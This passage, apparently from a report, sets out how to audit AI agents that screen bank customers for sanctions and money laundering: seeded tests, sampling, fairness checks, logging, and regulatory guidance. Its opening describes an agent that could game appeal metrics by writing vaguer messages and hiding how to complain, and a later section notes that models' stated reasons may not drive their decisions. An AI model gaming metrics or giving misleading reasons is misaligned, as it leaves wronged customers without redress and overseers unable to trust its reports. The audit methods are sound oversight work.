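The bank should not reward the agent for few appeals or few overturns, because the agent could lower both numbers by writing vaguer messages or not telling customers how to complain. The customers it had wronged would then be even less likely to appear in its training data.

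## Auditing decisions, errors and appeals

An audit has to look for errors that nobody has complained about, because a launderer won't report a wrongly cleared alert and many wrongly restricted customers never appeal. The audit proposed here plants test cases, investigates random samples of cleared alerts and restricted customers, and compares results between groups. Supervisors in the EU, the United States, Britain and Singapore have published relevant guidance, but much of it doesn't yet apply to AI agents.

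### Looking for misses

The most direct way to test sanctions screening is seeding. The bank creates fake customers with the details of people on sanctions lists, spells their names in the ways real customers might, and checks whether the system stops them. Only a few staff know which customers are fake, and software prevents any payment or official report involving them from leaving the bank.

The seeds should enter before the name filter, because every stage can miss listed people. In Huyut's experiment, the fuzzy filter raised no alert on 83 of 1,200 listed people, and the Gemma model then cleared another 17. An audit of the model alone would have found a miss rate of 1.5%, but the whole process missed 8.3%.

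Seeding covers only the disguises that auditors think of, and the test cases can be faulty, as with Huyut's date bug. The bank therefore also needs to investigate real alerts. Huyut recommends sampling the ones the model cleared, because a person will look at the escalated ones anyway.

Auditors can sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose an agent clears 10,000 laundering alerts, of which 1,000 scored just below its cut-off for escalation. Auditors investigate 500 of these borderline alerts and find ten real cases, which suggests about 20 in that group. They also investigate 450 of the other 9,000 and find one, which suggests about 20 more, so the agent probably missed about 40 in total. If reviewers confirmed 120 real cases among the escalated alerts, the estimated miss rate is 40 out of 160, or 25%. Half of the estimated misses depend on one case, so the auditors should investigate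 more of the 9,000 before relying on this figure.

Some real cases never raise an alert. Auditors can look for them through what banks call below-the-line testing, in which they lower the alert threshold in a test and investigate a sample of the extra alerts. If a name filter is set at 85 out of 100, they might review matches that score 75 to 84. That range would still miss "Mellat Ins. Co.", which scored 54 against its own full name before the software tidied the text. Seeded test cases have to cover such names, because a random sample of customers without alerts would almost never include a listed person.

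### How many tests are enough

If *n* independent tests find no misses, the bank can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. With a miss rate of *m*, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is higher if the tests find any misses.

| Seeded cases | Upper limit with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
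|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Showing that the miss rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no misses, but exposing a poor system takes far fewer. A model that misses 1.5% of listed people has a 95% chance of missing at least one person in 200 tests.

These limits assume that the tests are independent. The bank learns less from testing ten spellings of each of 300 names than from testing 3,000 different names. If it finds a miss, fixes the fault and repeats the same tests, a clean result mostly shows that it fixed that fault. The bank needs to test new cases to learn more than that.

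By the same arithmetic, sampling cleared alerts can't replace seeding for sanctions. The invented bank has about 10,000 alerts, nine or ten of which concern listed people. Suppose its agent clears nearly all of them, and auditors investigate 3,000 at random without finding a listed person. The other 7,000 alerts could still include eight that concern listed people, which is most of the total.

### Checking the customers a bank has restricted

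To find wrongful restrictions, auditors should take a random sample of all holds, freezes, refusals and closures that began in a given period, whether or not the customer complained. A sample of currently frozen accounts would contain too many long freezes. Someone who had no part in the original decision should investigate each case, starting with those in which customers still can't use their money.

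The auditor should record separately whether the customer was innocent and whether the evidence at the time justified the restriction. A one-day hold on the shop owner's payment can be reasonable even though the owner is innocent. Freezing the whole account because a name and birth year matched would fail the test proposed earlier, even if the owner later turned out to be the listed person.

Auditors won't be able to settle every case, especially when the bank suspects laundering. If they examine 200 restrictions and find 30 unjustified, 130 justified and 40 unclear, they should report that between 15% and 35% were unjustified. Leaving out the unclear cases would give 19%, which assumes that they were unjustified at the same rate as the others.

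### What to measure

| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Real cases cleared or never flagged ÷ all real cases | It leaves out cases that nobody found |
| Wrongful-restriction rate | Unjustified restrictions ÷ all restrictions in the random sample | It falls if the bank adds many justified short holds |
| Calibration gap, for each type of case | Average stated probability − share of cases that were real | Errors in opposite directions can cancel out |
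| Time to restore access | Time from the start of an unjustified restriction until the customer can use the money | It looks short if the bank ignores people who are still waiting |
| Overturn rate | Decisions reversed on appeal ÷ appeals decided | It depends on who appeals |
| Appeal rate | Restricted customers who appeal ÷ all restricted customers | It is low if customers accept the decision or can't find out how to appeal |

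The bank should also report unjustified restrictions per 1,000 customers, so that adding justified holds can't hide a growing number of wrong ones. To measure calibration, it needs the outcomes of both cleared and escalated alerts, and must weight the sampled cases as in the example above.

Suppose a bank wrongly freezes ten accounts, releases six after two days, and still has the other four frozen after 60 days. If it reports the average time to restore access as two days, it leaves out the four worst cases. It should instead report that 60% of the customers had access within two days and 40% were still waiting after 60 days.

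### Why a low overturn rate can mislead

A low overturn rate can mean that a bank makes good decisions or that wronged customers can't appeal effectively. The two invented banks below have the same rate.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers restricted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly restricted | 20 | 300 |
| Appeals | 300 | 40 |
| Decisions overturned | 15 | 2 |
| Overturn rate | 5% | 5% |
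| Appeal rate | 30% | 4% |
| Wrongly restricted customers who got a reversal | 75% | 0.7% |

Bank A explains its decisions and has a complaint button in its app. Bank B accepts appeals only by post and doesn't tell customers which document would help, so even people with a good case tend to lose. Bank B's low appeal rate is a warning sign, but a bank that rarely made mistakes and explained its decisions well might also get few appeals. Auditors could tell the difference by reviewing a random sample of 200 restrictions from each bank, where they would find about four wrong ones at Bank A and 60 at Bank B.

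Successful appeals show the minimum number of mistakes. For example, Bank of America's refunds after appeals show that at least 10% of its rejections of Californian card claims were wrong.

### Testing for unequal treatment

A high overall catch rate can hide large differences between groups. Huyut's fuzzy filter caught 93.1% of listed people overall. With Turkish spellings, it caught 90.5% of people with Cyrillic names but only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the Arabic-origin names but also flag more innocent people with similar ones, so the group with the highest miss rate can also get more false alerts.

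No public study appears to have measured how often banks wrongly restrict customers of different origins. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch foundation, cites several reports of discrimination by banks in the Netherlands. It says the bank ING acknowledged widespread discrimination, although the title of ING's own statement refers more cautiously to discrimination that customers experienced. It also quotes the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, as finding that financial institutions sometimes discriminate against the public. The Council added that it was unclear who would enforce the ban on discrimination in the new EU rules. These accounts justify testing for discrimination, but they don't include rates for comparing groups.

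Auditors can use paired cases to test whether the agent treats similar people alike. They can reuse the method proposed for training, in which Yusuf Rahman and Peter Collins make identical deposits, but they need new pairs because the agent may have learned the old ones. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the agent escalates only the Rahman version 40 times and only the Collins version 15 times. If the name made no difference, those 55 pairs would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen only about once in 1,000 tests. Pairs in which both versions get the same result don't show which name the agent favours, so auditors should write cases that are hard to decide.

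An audit can also use pairs of cases that differ only in the customer's nationality or in the script of the customer's name. Under the policy in Huyut's experiment, a different nationality is not enough to clear a sanctions alert, so changing only the nationality should never turn an escalation into a clearance. Writing the name in Arabic instead of Latin letters shouldn't change the result either, provided the list entry contains both forms.

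Comparing pairs of similar cases can't reveal unfairness that comes from the rules themselves. Suppose a bank restricts 50 of 1,000 customers who have family in a country it considers high-risk (5%), mostly because of a rule about transfers to that country, and 90 of its 9,000 other customers (1%). If auditors compare only people who send money to that country, the gap may disappear, because the rule treats all of them alike.

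Auditors therefore also have to check whether the rule finds crime. If investigations confirm only one of the 50 restrictions but 18 of the 90, the bank is restricting people with family in that country on much weaker evidence. Dropping the rule could spare up to 49 innocent people and miss at most one real case. But confirmation rates can differ even if the bank applies the same probability threshold to everyone, because a group with more clear-cut criminals will have a higher rate.

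Comparing error rates between groups of real customers is difficult because EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and religion, and because small differences take large samples to detect. If a bank wrongly restricts 1% of one group and 2% of another, auditors need about 2,300 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sample size also limits tests with seeds. Dividing 3,000 seeds among six types of name leaves 500 of each, and finding no misses for one type shows only that its miss rate is below 0.6%.

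### What the log must hold

An auditor can judge a decision only by seeing what the agent and reviewer knew at the time. Banks can't rely on memory for this, as the FCA found when firms changed their stated reasons for closing accounts. A log for the shop owner's case would need the following.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The customer data and documents the agent saw, as they stood then | A birthplace added later could make the original decision look careless |
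| The list entry, with the versions of the list and the policy | Governments amend entries, and banks change their policies |
| The model version, instructions, settings and search results | A different version might have reached a different decision |
| The stated probability and each recommendation | Auditors need them to check calibration and see what changed on appeal |
| The agent's reasons, with links to evidence | Auditors can compare them with the facts |
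| What the human reviewer saw, decided and wrote, with times | It shows whether the review was more than a formality |
| Every message sent or received | It shows whether the customer knew about the restriction and how to appeal |

The log needs to include the agent's original output, because running the model again may give a different answer. Huyut used settings meant to make the models' answers repeatable, but warns that providers can change the model versions they serve.

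The log should also keep replies that the bank's software couldn't read. One model in Huyut's pilot gave a usable decision on only 59.3% of 150 alerts, because its hidden reasoning used up the space for its answer. Huyut treated unreadable replies as escalations, which prevents misses but could overload reviewers.

A detailed log creates a security risk. Privacy First warns that large stores of financial data, which firms may keep for up to five years after a customer leaves, attract criminals. The bank should therefore log only the fields the agent used and limit who can read them.

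### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its decision. The decisions of Huyut's three models agreed with their own stated assessments in 98.6% to 100% of alerts, but the few contradictions caused most of the Qwen model's misses.

Auditors can test a reason by changing the fact it cites, as Torres and colleagues did with laundering alerts. If the agent recommends releasing the shop owner's payment because the fathers' names differ, auditors can make the names match and run the case again. If the agent still recommends release without another good reason, the fathers' names probably didn't determine its original decision.

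### Testing again after an update

A change to one part of a screening system can cause errors in another. When Huyut added a second name filter, the system raised alerts on 22 more listed people. But the fixed rule sent only two more people to level 2, because it cleared alerts with low fuzzy scores, including those the second filter had added. A test of the new filter alone would not have shown that most of the improvement was lost before level 2.

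Before changing a model, list, policy or filter, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same seeds and recent alerts, then examine every case where their results differ. If each version misses a different three of 3,000 listed people, the totals are equal, but the new version lets through three people the old one would have stopped.

After a list update, the bank also needs seeds based on the new entries, and has to recheck the customers on its false hit list. A provider can change a hosted model without warning, so the bank could run 200 fresh seeds every day. If the miss rate jumped to 1.5%, the bank would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss that day. It can keep the full set of 3,000 seeds for planned changes.

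### The EU's draft monitoring guidelines

In June 2026 AMLA published draft guidelines on how firms should monitor customers for money laundering. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms must be able to explain their monitoring, test it regularly and document it. If they materially change their methods, they must follow a documented process for validating the new ones. Using AI does not in itself prove that monitoring works.

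Firms may close alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk. This condition is partly circular, because the agent that closes an alert may also be the one that found nothing suspicious. Investigating a sample of closed alerts would show whether the firm meets the condition.

Under AMLA's draft guidelines, firms should review their monitoring using its past performance, the results of escalations and suspicious activity reports, and new criminal threats. CMS's summary of the draft doesn't mention appeals or wrongful restrictions, although these could count as "any other pertinent input". A firm could follow that list and still not know how many innocent customers it had restricted. AMLA took comments until 3 September and planned to issue the final guidelines by the end of the year.

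The Electronic Money Association asked AMLA to specify the scope and frequency of data tests and how firms should fix the faults they find. It also wants AMLA to confirm that firms may choose not to use AI. Accountancy Europe, which represents accountants, similarly opposes any expectation that firms buy costly automated systems that don't suit their business.

The draft doesn't require firms to understand every technical detail of a model. The Electronic Money Association argues that they shouldn't need a vendor's source code, model parameters or training data either. That is reasonable for the tests proposed here, which examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Auditors would instead need permission to run thousands of test cases, and notice of every change to the model.

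Privacy First wants AMLA to ban automated risk profiling. It cites an Amnesty International report and a Dutch state commission that called on the government to stop using data-driven profiling to detect fraud and crime. It also says the Dutch Court of Audit found no evidence that banks' money-laundering controls are effective. These are good reasons to demand proof that a system works, but weaker reasons for a complete ban, which would leave more decisions to staff, who can also discriminate.

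Privacy First also proposes national centres where customers could complain about how firms apply the rules. The complaints would give AMLA evidence that doesn't come from the firms, although it would leave out people who don't complain.

### Guidance in the United States, Britain and Singapore

American banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple fixed rules, and it also excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the kind of system described here, the guidance would cover a statistical model that scores laundering alerts, but not the language model that investigates them or the rule that compares dates of birth.

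The new guidance also replaces a 2021 statement on models used for money-laundering compliance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but KPMG, an accountancy firm, notes that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so more specific guidance may follow.

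In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to list their models, rank them by risk, make a senior manager responsible and have independent staff validate the models. These principles on model risk took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so they don't cover many payment firms.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines in October 2026 that expressly cover AI agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are responsible for third-party AI as well as their own. The 2025 draft, which Mondo Visione reproduces, lists controls for fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and model changes. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*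 summarises an earlier MAS review, which describes testing subgroups separately and simulating attacks.

Firms have until October 2027 to prepare for the rules on oversight and until October 2028 to prepare for controls over a model's life cycle, which are the most relevant to these audits, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

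### Who can see enough to audit

Secrecy about suspicious activity reports limits who can carry out a full audit. American and EU law generally bars banks from disclosing the reports to outsiders as well as to the customer, except for supervisors and certain other authorities. A bank therefore can't give complete money-laundering files to a consumer group or a university. Its internal auditors can usually see the files, but they work for the bank. Supervisors are independent and can see the files, but they only have time to examine a small share.

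Outside auditors can run the seeded sanctions tests and the paired cases, since these use synthetic customers and don't expose confidential data. The bank's internal auditors can investigate the samples of real laundering cases, and a supervisor can recheck some of their conclusions.

Internal auditors should also test whether the bank's messages reveal which customers it has reported. In the earlier example, 400 customers got the same message about a restriction, and the bank had reported 50 of them. Auditors could give a colleague all the messages and their dates, without the reports, and ask the colleague to pick the 50 customers most likely to have been reported. Random guessing would get about six right. If the colleague got 20 right, the wording or timing of the messages would be revealing who had been reported.

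Regulators could publish the main measures without exposing any individual report, as long as the groups were large enough. For example, the FCA could ask firms to investigate a random sample of the account closures they already report to it and state how many were unjustified.
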